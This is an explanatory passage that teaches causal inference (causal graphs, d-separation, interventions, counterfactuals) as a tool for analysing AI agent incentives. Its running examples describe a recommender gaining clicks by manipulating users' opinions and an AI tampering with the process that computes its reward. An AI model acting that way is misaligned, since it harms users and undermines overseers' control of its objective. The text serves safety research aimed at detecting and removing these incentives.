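# Causal Inference Textbooks as Preparation for Analysing the Incentives of AI Agents

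## Why students of AI incentives are sent to books on causal inference

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies causes and effects, such as whether a drug cures a disease or whether a tax reduces smoking, and by how much. Most readers of its textbooks have data and want to answer a question of this kind. Since about 2019, a much smaller group of readers has come from AI safety, where researchers use causal theory to analyse the incentives of AI systems. Given an objective and an environment, they ask what a system trained on that objective would benefit from knowing or controlling.

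*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the video game Pong as a simple example. A system trained to win at Pong gains by sending the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and therefore by learning where those places are. Both aims follow from the score and the rules of the game, though nobody wrote them into the objective. They are harmless in Pong, but the same reasoning can show that a program sorting job applications benefits from information about applicants' ethnicity, or that a learning system would gain by taking over the mechanism that computes its reward. Designers who learn this in advance know which information and points of influence to protect.

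### A recommender that can change its audience

A content recommender is a recurring example in this literature. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses an estimate of a user's opinions to choose a series of posts to show them, and earns reward when the user clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, and don't want it to show polarising material to make the user's clicks easier to predict. However, the system earns the same reward for a click either way.

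Posts can lead to clicks in two ways. A user may see a post, like it and click, or the posts may first shift the user's opinions, which then change what the user clicks on. If agitated users are more predictable than calm ones, a recommender can raise its click rate by showing posts that agitate. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 2019 talk in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described this effect, saying that the system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

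Both papers propose the same fix. Designers cannot stop posts from influencing opinions, so they change the system's objective. They reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user as he or she was before the recommender started. The system then gets no reward for changing the user's mind, but it is still rewarded for showing posts the user would like. However, if the predictor is trained on data from users whom earlier posts had already influenced, the reward again includes the effects of manipulation. To avoid this, *Agent Incentives* suggests training the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

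The diagram in these papers is a sketch, and other researchers have since modelled the same feedback in more detail. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a user's next opinion combines their initial opinion, the opinions of people around them and, if they clicked, the direct influence of the recommended content. In this model, a click benefits the user and also changes their opinion.

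### Agents, policies and incentives

In this literature, an agent is anything that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. A 2023 introduction to the subject by Everitt, Hammond and colleagues counts animals, humans and organisations as agents, so the word doesn't imply a machine or consciousness. Neither does "want", which the papers use freely as shorthand for what would raise the agent's score.

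The analysis represents anything an agent might observe or affect as a random variable, a quantity that can take one of several values, each with some probability. Examples are the user's opinion and the number of clicks. Utility is the variable that scores the outcome, which for the recommender is the number of clicks. Because a user's behaviour is uncertain, the recommender is trained to maximise expected utility, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing a decision based on what it observes, such as "show the cycling post whenever the estimate classifies the user as a cyclist". A policy may also leave part of the decision to chance. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

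An incentive is a secondary aim that an agent's objective and environment together produce. Carey and colleagues point out that a pilot has an incentive to move to a safe altitude, which is different for an aeroplane and a helicopter. Analysing a system's incentives therefore requires a description of its environment, but not knowledge of how the system works inside. The analysis assumes only that the agent is clever enough to do what helps it reach its goal. This assumption makes the analysis attractive, but it is also why Carey and colleagues call its predictions imperfect. A badly trained recommender, for example, may never learn that changing opinions would help it reach its goal.

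### Why correlations do not settle the matter

Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), uses a lawn to explain why these questions need causal theory. A sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy 90 per cent of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10 per cent of the time when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can therefore put the chance that the sprinkler is on at 90 per cent. If a gardener lays healthy turf, however, that chance stays at 50 per cent, because laying turf does not affect the sprinkler. If the gardener turns the sprinkler on instead, the chance of healthy grass rises to 90 per cent.

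A table of how often each combination of sprinkler on or off and grass wet or dry occurs fits a causal arrow from sprinkler to grass as well as one from grass to sprinkler. Anyone who wants to predict the effect of an action has to know which way the arrow points, and that knowledge comes from outside the table.

An AI agent acts, so its incentives depend on what its actions cause. Suppose a platform's records show that users with extreme opinions click more predictably. The recommender may have made their opinions extreme, or they may have arrived with those opinions and been shown posts they liked. The records could look the same in both cases, but if posts don't affect opinions, the recommender has nothing to gain by trying to change them.

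The two halves of the incentive question also require different readings of a causal diagram. In a 2023 post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues observe that information passes both ways along a causal arrow, while influence passes only forwards. Wet ground is evidence of rain and rain is evidence of wet ground, but wetting the ground does not cause rain. Working out what an agent would gain by knowing therefore takes a subtler reading of the diagram than working out what it can control.

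How strictly incentive analysis depends on causal knowledge is less settled than some summaries suggest. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a summary from June 2021, Everitt, Carey and colleagues state flatly that one must know the causal relationships in the environment to infer incentives. The result behind this statement comes from Miller, Milli and Hardt's 2019 study of people adapting their behaviour to a classifier. Two years after the summary, Everitt and colleagues still listed as future work the question of which kinds of incentive strictly require a causal model. The sprinkler argument does not depend on the answer, because any claim about what an agent can gain by changing something is a claim about the effects of changing it.

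### From decision aids to AI systems

Influence diagrams predate the worry about AI. They represent a decision problem using different symbols for choices, uncertain facts and payoffs, connected by arrows. Carey traces them to work by Miller and colleagues in 1976 and by Howard and Matheson in 1984. Analysts used them to help people make better decisions and to calculate the value of a piece of information or a degree of control. Ronald Howard had defined the value of information in 1966 as the improvement a decision-maker could expect from learning a fact before choosing, and Ross Shachter defined the corresponding value of control in 1986.

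Ordinary influence diagrams are only partly causal. They specify the effects of the decision, but not what would happen if somebody intervened on another variable. The causal models of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work dominates the reading lists in this field, handle interventions on any variable but do not mark any variables as decisions or payoffs. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed a hybrid of the two in 2002.

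AI safety researchers took up the combination in 2019. Carey's thesis describes conversations that year with Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, about whether Pearl's models might be relevant to safety problems. They met at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre in Oxford. Earlier analysts had used influence diagrams to advise a person. In the words of *Agent Incentives*, the researchers "invert the perspective" by using the diagrams to predict what a trained system will do.

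In a 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues asked which variables an agent would gain by observing and which it would gain by controlling. In a January 2020 preprint, Carey and colleagues criticised the resulting definitions because they included things an agent cannot do. By those definitions, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude even when the altimeter is broken beyond repair. The chess program and the pilot would benefit, but that reveals little about how either will behave. Carey and colleagues therefore added two narrower concepts, one for what an agent can control and would gain by controlling, and the other for what its best decisions respond to.

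Late in 2020 Carey and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, which according to FHI also included researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. *Agent Incentives*, which appeared at AAAI in 2021, merged the two preprints. It kept all four concepts but renamed three, so some terms differ in the older papers.

| What the concept picks out | Name in the preprints | Name since 2021 |
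|---|---|---|
| What the agent would gain by knowing before it decides | Observation incentive | Value of information |
| What the agent would gain by controlling, if it could | Intervention incentive | Value of control |
| Which changes in the world its best decisions react to | Response incentive | Response incentive |
| What it can affect and also gains by affecting | Control incentive | Instrumental control incentive |

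The user's opinions before any post appears are worth knowing to the recommender, and its best choice of posts may well depend on them, but it cannot change them. The user's later opinions come too late to inform that choice, but the recommender can change them and may gain by doing so, which puts them in the last row of the table.

The group's work on reward tampering, an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that computes its reward, has a similar history. Everitt and Marcus Hutter circulated a preprint in 2019, and the journal *Synthese* published a much-revised version with two more authors in 2021. The 2021 papers are the ones to read on both subjects. The group marks the two incentive preprints as superseded on its website.

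### The reading list and its mismatch

On the same website, the Causal Incentives Working Group suggests that newcomers start with *The Book of Why*, Pearl's popular account of causality. They can then read *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer* (2016), by Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell, for the formal frameworks and plenty of exercises. The group puts *Causality*, Pearl's full treatise, last, warning that it is not an easy read and singling out chapters 1, 3 and 7. The website still gave this advice in April 2025.

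The recommended chapters of *Causality* still suit the core papers. Carey and colleagues' proofs use a theorem about independence in graphs from chapter 1 and a rule for reasoning about interventions from chapter 3. Chapter 7 defines structural causal models, on which both their preprint and *Agent Incentives* are based.

Readers outside the group only partly agree with its recommendations. Neal's (2020) comparison of causal inference books calls the *Primer* probably the best first book for most people and recommends *Causality* only to aspiring experts. In the LessWrong forum thread *choosing a book on causality*, someone who had found *The Book of Why* not technical enough asked whether to read the *Primer* or *Causality*. One person who had not read *Causality* favoured the *Primer* as short and fairly easy. Another recommended neither, calling *Causality* too dense and the *Primer* full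 of errors. The group's list does not mention *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017), by Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, a more mathematical textbook aimed largely at readers from machine learning.

None of these books was written for analysing AI agents. They usually deal with drawing causal conclusions from data. For example, a researcher has records of who took a treatment and who recovered, suspects that a third factor influenced both, and needs to know whether the treatment's effect can still be calculated from the records, and how. Even work with "incentives" in its title can belong to this tradition. *Causal Inference under Incentives*, by Harris and Syrgkanis, surveys methods for estimating the effects of treatments when the people treated have reason to behave strategically. The incentives in that survey belong to the human subjects and complicate the measurement.

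In most incentive analysis, the analyst draws a causal graph, assumes its arrows are correct without a study to establish them, and reasons from it to what an optimal agent might do. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) acknowledges that this requires knowing the causal relationships in advance, but argues that they often follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective. That is a fair answer for much of the recommender. Its engineers know that it reads an estimate of the user's opinions and that clicks feed its reward because they built it that way, and statistics could not make them more certain.

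The arrow from posts to opinions is harder to justify because it is a claim about people. A graph without numbers can also show only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, so an analyst who wants to compare the incentive to manipulate people with the incentive to simply show them good posts needs measurements. Both problems call for experiments or careful work with logged data. The chapters on estimation, which an incentive analyst could otherwise skip, teach these methods.

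## Causal graphs: independence and intervention

An incentive analyst can skip much of what the textbooks teach about estimation, but needs what they teach about causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first variable directly influences the second. Whether an influence is direct depends on which other variables are in the graph. In a graph of only a light switch and a bulb, an arrow runs from the switch to the bulb. If the graph also includes the electrical circuit, one arrow runs from the switch to the circuit and another from the circuit to the bulb instead.

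Textbooks call this kind of graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. It is directed because every line is an arrow, and acyclic because following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. A DAG can still represent feedback if it has separate nodes for each moment. For example, if a user's opinions influence which posts they see, and the posts then influence their opinions, the graph has one node for the opinions before the posts and another for the opinions afterwards.

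The terms for how nodes are related come from family trees. If an arrow runs from X to Y, then X is a parent of Y and Y is a child of X. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, while a path in general may follow some arrows forwards and others backwards. If a directed path runs from X to Z, then X is an ancestor of Z and Z is a descendant of X.

Small conventions differ between books and papers. *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) does not count a node as its own descendant, while *Agent Incentives* (Everitt and colleagues) allows directed paths of length zero, which lead from a node to itself. A rule about "nodes with a directed path to the utility" therefore covers the utility node in *Agent Incentives*, but might not in other texts.

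### One factor per node

A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values that a set of variables can take. For ten variables with two values each, that means a table of 1,024 rows. A causal graph allows a shorter description, because each variable needs only its probabilities given the values of its parents. Multiplying these gives the joint distribution:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

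Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula is the factorisation of the distribution, with one factor for each node. The factor for a node without parents is its unconditional probability.

*Causal Inference in Statistics*, the *Primer* on the working group's reading list, uses the chain clouds → rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement as an example. Few people could guess the joint probability of clouds, no rain, dry pavement and slippery pavement. It is easier to estimate the factors, which are the probability of clouds and the probability of each later variable given the one before it. The book suggests 0.5 for clouds, 0.75 for no rain given clouds, 0.9 for dry pavement given no rain, and 0.05 for slippery pavement given dry pavement, which multiply to about 0.017. The full table for these variables has 16 rows and requires 15 numbers,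 since the last follows from the rest. The factors require only seven, one for clouds and two for each of the other variables.

The factorisation assumes that the noise terms, which are the influences on each variable that the graph leaves out, are independent of one another. If two variables in the graph share a cause, that cause must therefore be in the graph too. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow from posts to opinions allows for a large or tiny effect, while its absence rules out any direct effect.

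### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among cases that share a value of the third. Whether a graph guarantees independence depends on how the arrows meet at the nodes between the two variables.

In a chain, A → B → C, A influences C through B. The position of a light switch is evidence about whether the bulb is on, but it adds nothing once you know whether the circuit is closed. In a fork, A ← B → C, B influences both A and C. Ice cream sales and violent crime are correlated over a year because both rise in hot weather. If temperature is their only link, sales don't help predict crime among days with the same temperature. In both structures, A and C are usually dependent, but they become independent once B is known.

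In a collider, A → B ← C, two arrows meet head to head, and the pattern reverses. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, because neither affects the other and they have no common cause. The bell rings in three of the four equally likely results: heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads. The first coin is heads in two of these, so for a listener who hears the bell, the chance that it is heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the listener then learns that the second coin landed heads, only heads–heads and tails–heads remain, and the chance falls to 1/2. If the second coin instead landed tails, the first must be heads. So once the listener knows that the bell rang, learning how one coin landed changes the probabilities for the other.

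Indirect evidence of the bell has the same effect. The *Primer* adds an unreliable witness, who always reports the bell when it rings and half the time when it doesn't. Given a report, the chance that the first coin is heads is 0.5/0.875, or about 0.57. Learning that the second coin is heads lowers it to 0.5. The report is a descendant of the collider, and conditioning on it makes the coins dependent, but less strongly than conditioning on the bell itself.

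The book suggests that this surprises people because they expect a correlation to come either from one thing causing the other or from a common cause. Selecting cases by the value of a collider can also create one. Peters and colleagues adapt an example from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, in which half of all men are handsome, half are friendly, and the two traits are independent. Men with both traits are in a relationship and other men are single, except that chance reverses the outcome for 10 per cent. Among single men, only 10 per cent of the handsome ones are friendly, against 50 per cent of the others. Anyone who studied only single men would conclude that good looks go with unfriendliness. Records that cover only the users who stayed on a platform can mislead its analysts in the same way, because several things influence whether a user stays.

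### d-separation

Most graphs have several paths between two variables, and each path may have many nodes. The rule for reading independences from such a graph is d-separation, where the d stands for "directional". Pearl introduced it in 1986, and he and Thomas Verma published a proof two years later.

Take a path between two nodes and a set Z of variables whose values are known. Z blocks the path if at least one of these conditions holds:

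- The path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, and the middle node B is in Z.
- The path contains a collider A → B ← C, and neither B nor any descendant of B is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. If any path stays open, X and Y are d-connected given Z. Z can be empty, in which case only colliders block paths.

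An example from the *Primer*, with the letters changed, has the arrows A → B ← C → D and B → E. A and D are independent when no other variable is known, because the collider at B blocks the only path between them. Knowing B or its descendant E opens the path. Knowing both B and C blocks it again, this time at the fork. Adding a common cause T of A and D makes them dependent. Learning T makes them independent, also learning B makes them dependent again, and then learning C makes them independent once more. More knowledge can therefore create or remove a dependence, and intuition is a poor guide to which will happen.

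The incentive papers apply the rule to an agent's observations. An observation cannot help the agent choose if what the agent already knows, including its own decision, d-separates that observation from the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues add to the definition that Z also blocks a path when one of the path's endpoints is in Z. Peters and colleagues don't need this condition because they require the sets of variables not to overlap. When the sets do overlap, the extra condition gives the sensible answer, because a variable whose value is already known provides no new information.

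D-separation guarantees that variables are independent, but d-connected variables can be independent too. Suppose X raises Y, Y raises W, and X also lowers W directly by exactly the same amount. The two effects cancel, so X and W are independent even though two open paths connect them. Peters and colleagues work through a linear version and cite a result by Spirtes and colleagues that exact cancellation has probability zero for coefficients drawn at random from positive densities. A distribution is "faithful" to its graph if all its independences follow from d-separation.

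That argument is weaker when someone has chosen the coefficients for a purpose. A good thermostat runs the heating just enough to offset the cold outside, so a record of indoor and outdoor temperatures may show no correlation, even though the weather affects the room both directly and through the heating. Agents also adjust their behaviour to reach a target, so a missing correlation in records of that behaviour is weak evidence that there is no influence. Inferring independence from a graph does not have this problem.

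Different graphs, such as a chain and a fork, can also imply the same independences. This is one reason data alone often cannot determine which way an arrow points.

### Interventions and the do-operator

So far we have used the graph to work out what one variable is evidence for. We can also use it to work out what happens when somebody changes a variable. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl writes do(X=x) for the intervention that sets X to x.

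On the graph, do(X=x) deletes every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows in place. In the factorisation, it deletes the factor for X and puts the value x wherever X appears in the remaining factors. Take a graph in which Z influences X, and both Z and X influence Y. Its joint distribution is

P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

and after the intervention the distribution of the other two variables is

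P(z, y | do(X=x)) = P(z) × P(y | x, z)

The second line is an instance of the truncated factorisation, which some books call the g-formula. Equivalently, in a structural causal model, a function computes each variable from its parents and a noise term, and do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x.

Conditioning on X=x keeps all the factors and selects the cases in which X happened to have that value. According to the *Primer*, this changes "our perception about the world, not the world itself". In the sprinkler example, seeing healthy grass is conditioning, whereas laying turf is an intervention that deletes the arrow from the sprinkler to the grass.

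A variable can predict an outcome well even if changing it has no effect on that outcome. Peters and colleagues give a chain X₁ → Y → X₂ in which X₂ equals Y plus a little noise. X₂ predicts Y much better than X₁ does, but changing X₁ affects Y and changing X₂ does not. Someone who cares about Y therefore has an incentive to learn X₂ and to control X₁.

If X has no parents, intervening on X and conditioning on it give the same probabilities, because there are no arrows into X to delete. Randomised trials create this situation. When a coin toss decides who takes a drug, nothing about the patients influences their treatment, so the recovery rate among those who took the drug estimates what the rate would be if everyone took it.

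Deleting one factor also assumes that the other factors stay the same. The *Primer* warns that an intervention can have side effects. For example, forcing a patient to take a drug against their religious objections may affect recovery differently from an ordinary prescription. An analyst who expects such effects has to include them in the model.

### A worked example: inflammatory posts and clicks

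Suppose half of a platform's users are interested in politics, and the platform shows each user one post, either inflammatory or calm. According to its logs, inflammatory posts went to 80 per cent of the interested users and 20 per cent of the others. The probability of a click is 0.2, plus 0.5 if the user is interested, plus 0.1 if the post is inflammatory. The graph has arrows from interest to post, from interest to click and from post to click.

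| User | Post | Share of all users | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | Inflammatory | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Interested | Calm | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Not interested | Inflammatory | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Not interested | Calm | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Someone who compares click rates in the logs is conditioning on the post. Half of all users saw an inflammatory post, and their click rate was (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.7. Among users who saw a calm post, it was (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.3. Inflammatory posts seem to raise the click rate by 0.4.

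We calculate the effect of an intervention by deleting the factor that describes how the platform chose its posts. If every user sees an inflammatory post, half of them are still interested in politics and half are not, so the click rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If every user sees a calm post, it is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. The effect is 0.1, a quarter of the difference in the logs. The other 0.3 arises because 80 per cent of the users who saw inflammatory posts were interested in politics, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw calm ones, and interest adds 0.5 to the chance of a click.

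The answer depends on the direction of one arrow. Suppose a second platform chooses posts by coin toss, and its posts shape users' interests. After an inflammatory post, 80 per cent of users are interested in politics; after a calm one, 20 per cent are. If the click probabilities are the same as before, this platform's table is identical to the first one. But now the post has no parents in the graph, and changing the post changes users' interests. Showing everyone inflammatory posts produces a click rate of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, showing everyone calm posts produces 0.3, and the effect is the full 0.4.

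On the second platform, three quarters of what a recommender gains from inflammatory posts comes from changing what its users care about. On the first platform, the recommender gains nothing from changing users' interests. Records of users' interests from before they saw the posts would distinguish the two cases.

### Soft interventions

A soft intervention replaces the rule that determines a variable instead of fixing the variable's value. For example, a platform is more likely to change its rule for choosing posts than to show everybody the same kind. Everitt and colleagues define a soft intervention on X as replacing the function for X with a new function of the same parents and noise term. The intervention do(X=x) is the special case in which the new function is constant. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which applies causal models to the inner workings of neural networks, also treats ordinary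 "hard" interventions as a kind of soft intervention.

A soft intervention replaces one factor in the factorisation with another. Suppose the first platform now shows inflammatory posts to only 20 per cent of interested users, the same share as for everyone else. The chance of a click becomes 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 for interested users and stays at 0.22 for the others, so the overall click rate is 0.47. The rate was 0.50 under the old rule and would be 0.45 with no inflammatory posts.

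The *Primer* covers a version of this called conditional interventions, written do(X=g(Z)). In its example, a doctor gives a drug only to patients whose temperature exceeds a certain level, so the treatment X is a function g of the temperature Z. To predict the result, one works out the effect of the prescribed treatment at each temperature, then averages these effects, weighting each by how common that temperature is. An agent's policy has the same form, so comparing two policies means comparing two rules for the same node.

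Terms for interventions vary between texts, and the main thing to check is which inputs a variable's new rule may have. *SCOUT* (2026), on learning causal graphs from experiments, reserves "soft" for interventions in which a variable keeps its parents but its function or noise changes. Peters and colleagues call an intervention "imperfect" when the direct causes stay the same, and "atomic" when it fixes a value. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) defines a soft intervention as one that replaces a mechanism, and includes conditional interventions. If the new rule has inputs that the old one lacked, the graph gains arrows, which must not create a cycle.

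Soft interventions also describe changes in an agent's environment. In *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, Levine (2026) explains a theorem about what an agent must know if it performs well in many altered versions of its environment. Some of the alterations replace a variable's value with a function of that value, for instance by flipping yes to no.

### Confounding, adjustment and the do-calculus

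The first platform's logs are confounded. Peters and colleagues call the effect of X on Y confounded if P(y | do(x)) differs from P(y | x), usually because X and Y share a common cause, which here is the users' interest in politics. They also describe a 1999 study by Quinn and colleagues, which found that short-sightedness was more common among children with a night light in their room. The finding led to a patent, but later studies traced the correlation to the parents, since short-sighted parents are more likely to leave a light on and their children may inherit the condition.

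Data on kidney stone treatments, which Peters and colleagues also discuss, show how to correct for a recorded common cause. Of 700 patients, half had open surgery, which succeeded in 78 per cent of cases, and half had a less invasive procedure, which succeeded in 83 per cent. But open surgery did better on both small stones (93 per cent to 87) and large ones (73 to 69). Its overall rate was lower because more of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat. A fair comparison weights each treatment's success rates for small and large stones by how common each size is among all 700 patients. Open surgery then comes out ahead, by about 83 per cent to 78.

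This calculation is called adjustment, and its general formula is

P(y | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

where the sum runs over all values of Z. With interest in politics as Z, it gives 0.55 and 0.45 for the first platform, the same as deleting the factor by hand. Everything on the right-hand side is a frequency that somebody can count in records, so the formula predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

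According to the back-door criterion, the formula is correct if Z contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. On the second platform, interest is a descendant of the post, so adjusting for it would wrongly give an effect of 0.1 and leave out the 0.3 that comes from changing users' interests. Adding more variables to Z is not always safer, because one of them may be a collider that opens a new path.

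Sometimes a study has not recorded the common cause. In one of the *Primer*'s examples, socioeconomic status influences both who takes a drug and how much people weigh, and weight influences recovery. A study that recorded weight but not status can adjust for weight, which blocks the back-door path. In other graphs, no recorded variables satisfy the back-door criterion, but another calculation may still give the causal effect.

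The do-calculus is a general method for finding such calculations. It consists of three rules, published by Pearl in 1995, for rewriting probabilities that contain a do. The first lets the analyst drop an observation, the second exchange an intervention for an observation, and the third drop an intervention. Each applies only if certain variables are d-separated once certain arrows are removed from the graph. The analyst tries to reach an expression with no do in it, which can be calculated from non-experimental data. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, prove that the rules can derive a formula for any causal effect that can be calculated from a graph and such data. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) concludes that this "closes the chapter" on identifying causal effects without assumptions about the form of the functions. Huang and Valtorta's proof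 covers the standard problem, but *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) argues that the rules are incomplete for a more general one.

Analysts who drew the diagram themselves seldom need adjustment or the do-calculus, which are for people who have data from a system whose functions they don't know, often with some variables missing. An analyst who has written down the functions and probabilities can make the intervention in the model and calculate what follows. Everitt and colleagues do this in their recommender example, where they specify how posts affect opinions and how both affect clicks. If the functions are left unspecified, the analyst can use directed paths and d-separation to work out what could happen in some model with that graph. Variables that the agent cannot observe don't prevent the analysis, because they are still nodes in the analyst's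 diagram.

One exception is readers who want to check Carey and colleagues' proofs, which draw on the chapter of *Causality* that contains the do-calculus. The more practical exception applies when the numbers in the diagram have to come from logs. An engineer who wants to know whether inflammatory posts raise clicks by 0.1 or by 0.4 has the same problem as the doctors in the kidney stone example. The engineer may have an easier solution, because whoever runs the recommender can choose posts at random for a small share of users and compare the click rates directly.

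## Counterfactuals and effects that run along one path

An engineer who shows random posts to a sample of users learns how many extra clicks inflammatory posts produce on average. The experiment doesn't show whether a particular user who clicked on an inflammatory post would also have clicked on a neutral one, or how much of the extra clicking came from changed opinions. Both questions are about counterfactuals, the values variables would have taken in the same case if something had been different. A causal graph with probabilities is often not enough to answer them, so the incentive papers use a richer model.

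### What a structural causal model contains

A structural causal model (SCM), as Everitt and colleagues define it, is a causal graph with a noise variable and a function for each node, and a probability distribution under which the noise variables are independent. Once the noise variables have values, the functions determine the value of every node, starting with the nodes that have no parents. One setting of all the noise variables therefore describes one complete case, such as one user on one occasion.

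Take a recommender that shows each user one post. D is 1 if the post is inflammatory and 0 if it is neutral, O is 1 if the user's opinion has shifted, and U is 1 if the user clicks. The functions for opinion and clicks are

O = D × N_O

U = 1 if N_U ≤ 3 + D + 4O, and otherwise 0

N_O is 1 for half of users and 0 for the rest, so an inflammatory post shifts the opinions of half of users and a neutral post shifts nobody's. N_U is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, so the expected number of clicks is 0.3 + 0.1D + 0.4O. The recommender's policy is the function for D.

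Notation varies between texts. The incentive papers use U for utility, but Pearl uses it for noise. Peters and colleagues write N for noise, and Everitt and colleagues write ε.

### Two models that agree on every experiment

Each value of a variable's noise term determines a function from the variable's parents to the variable. If a click's only parent is the post, which is either inflammatory or neutral, there are four such functions and so four types of user: those who would click on either kind of post, on neither, only on an inflammatory one, or only on a neutral one.

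Peters and colleagues use this to build two SCMs that no experiment can tell apart. In a version of their example with posts and clicks, half of users in the first model click on any post and half click on none. In the second model, half click only on inflammatory posts and half click only on neutral ones. In both models, each type of post gets a click half the time. But if a user had seen the other type of post, the first model implies that they would have done the same thing, and the second implies that they would have done the opposite.

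The post has no effect on anyone in the first of these models, so its graph does not need an arrow. The same problem arises when the post clearly does have an effect:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who click on either post | 40% | 0% |
| Users who click only on an inflammatory post | 20% | 60% |
| Users who click only on a neutral post | 0% | 40% |
| Users who click on neither | 40% | 0% |
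| Click rate if everyone sees an inflammatory post | 60% | 60% |
| Click rate if everyone sees a neutral post | 40% | 40% |

Two thirds of users who clicked on an inflammatory post would also have clicked on a neutral one under model A, but none would have under model B. A randomised trial measures the last two rows, which are the same in both models. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012; first published in 2007) explains that experiments cannot in general reveal how the same individual would respond to two treatments, unless the analyst adds an assumption such as monotonicity. Here, monotonicity could mean that nobody would click on a neutral post but not an inflammatory one, which would leave model A as the only possibility.

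### Computing a counterfactual

Given an SCM and a record of what happened, a counterfactual takes three steps, which textbooks call abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what happened.
2. Replace the function of the variable that is to be different.
3. Recompute the other variables, keeping the noise from the first step.

Peters and colleagues give an example with the functions X = N_X, Y = X² + N_Y and Z = 2Y + X + N_Z. If X was 1, Y was 2 and Z was 4, then the noise terms N_X, N_Y and N_Z must have been 1, 1 and −1. To find what Z would have been if X had been 2, we replace the function for X with the constant 2 and keep the values of N_Y and N_Z. Y becomes 4 + 1 = 5, and Z becomes 10 + 2 − 1 = 11.

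Often the record only narrows down the values of the noise variables. Suppose a user of the recommender saw an inflammatory post, changed their opinion and clicked. Then N_O must have been 1 and N_U between 1 and 8. With a neutral post, the user's opinion would not have shifted, and they would have clicked only if N_U was 3 or less. The chance of that is 3/8, or 0.375. This is higher than the 0.3 chance that a user we know nothing about would click on a neutral post, because this user's click is evidence that they click easily.

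That answer depends on the function as well as the probabilities. Suppose each combination of post and opinion has its own independent ten-sided die, and the user clicks if the relevant die shows a low enough number. The click rates stay the same, but a click on an inflammatory post is no longer evidence about the die for neutral posts, so the answer falls to 0.3.

Judging a case after the fact with counterfactuals of this kind can lead to a different conclusion from the advice a decision-maker needed at the time. Peters and colleagues imagine a treatment that cures 99 per cent of patients with an eye disease but blinds the 1 per cent who have a rare condition. Without treatment, the 99 per cent go blind and the 1 per cent recover. A doctor treats a patient, who goes blind. The patient must have had the condition, so they would have recovered without treatment. The doctor still made the right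 decision, because nobody knew the patient had the condition and treatment had a 99 per cent chance of success.

### Potential responses and nested counterfactuals

The notation X_d stands for the variable X under the intervention do(D=d). Everitt and colleagues call it a potential response, while many statisticians call it a potential outcome and write it X(d). In the recommender, O(1) is a user's opinion after an inflammatory post and O(0) is their opinion after a neutral one. For half of users, O(1) = 1 and O(0) = 0, and for the rest, both are 0.

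This notation can describe one user under two interventions at once. To answer the question about the user who clicked, we need the probability that U(0) = 1, given that D, O and U were all 1. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that probabilities with a do cannot express this kind of question, because each describes only one "world". A fully specified SCM still determines the answer.

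In a nested counterfactual, an intervention sets a variable to one of its own potential responses. U(1, O(0)) is the number of clicks if the user sees an inflammatory post but has the opinion they would have had after a neutral one. Computing it for one user takes two runs of the model. The first run sets D = 0 and gives the opinion. The second uses the same noise, sets D = 1, and holds the opinion at its value from the first run. Twin networks draw both runs in one graph. Everitt and colleagues write the clicks in the second run as U with the subscript O_d, where d is the post in the first run. In their notation, the policy chooses the post in the second run.

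If the recommender posts inflammatory content, half of users change their opinions and the expected number of clicks is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it posts the same content but users hold the opinions they would have had after a neutral post, the expected number is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is the post's effect on clicks through users' opinions, and the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive uses this comparison.

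### Direct and indirect effects

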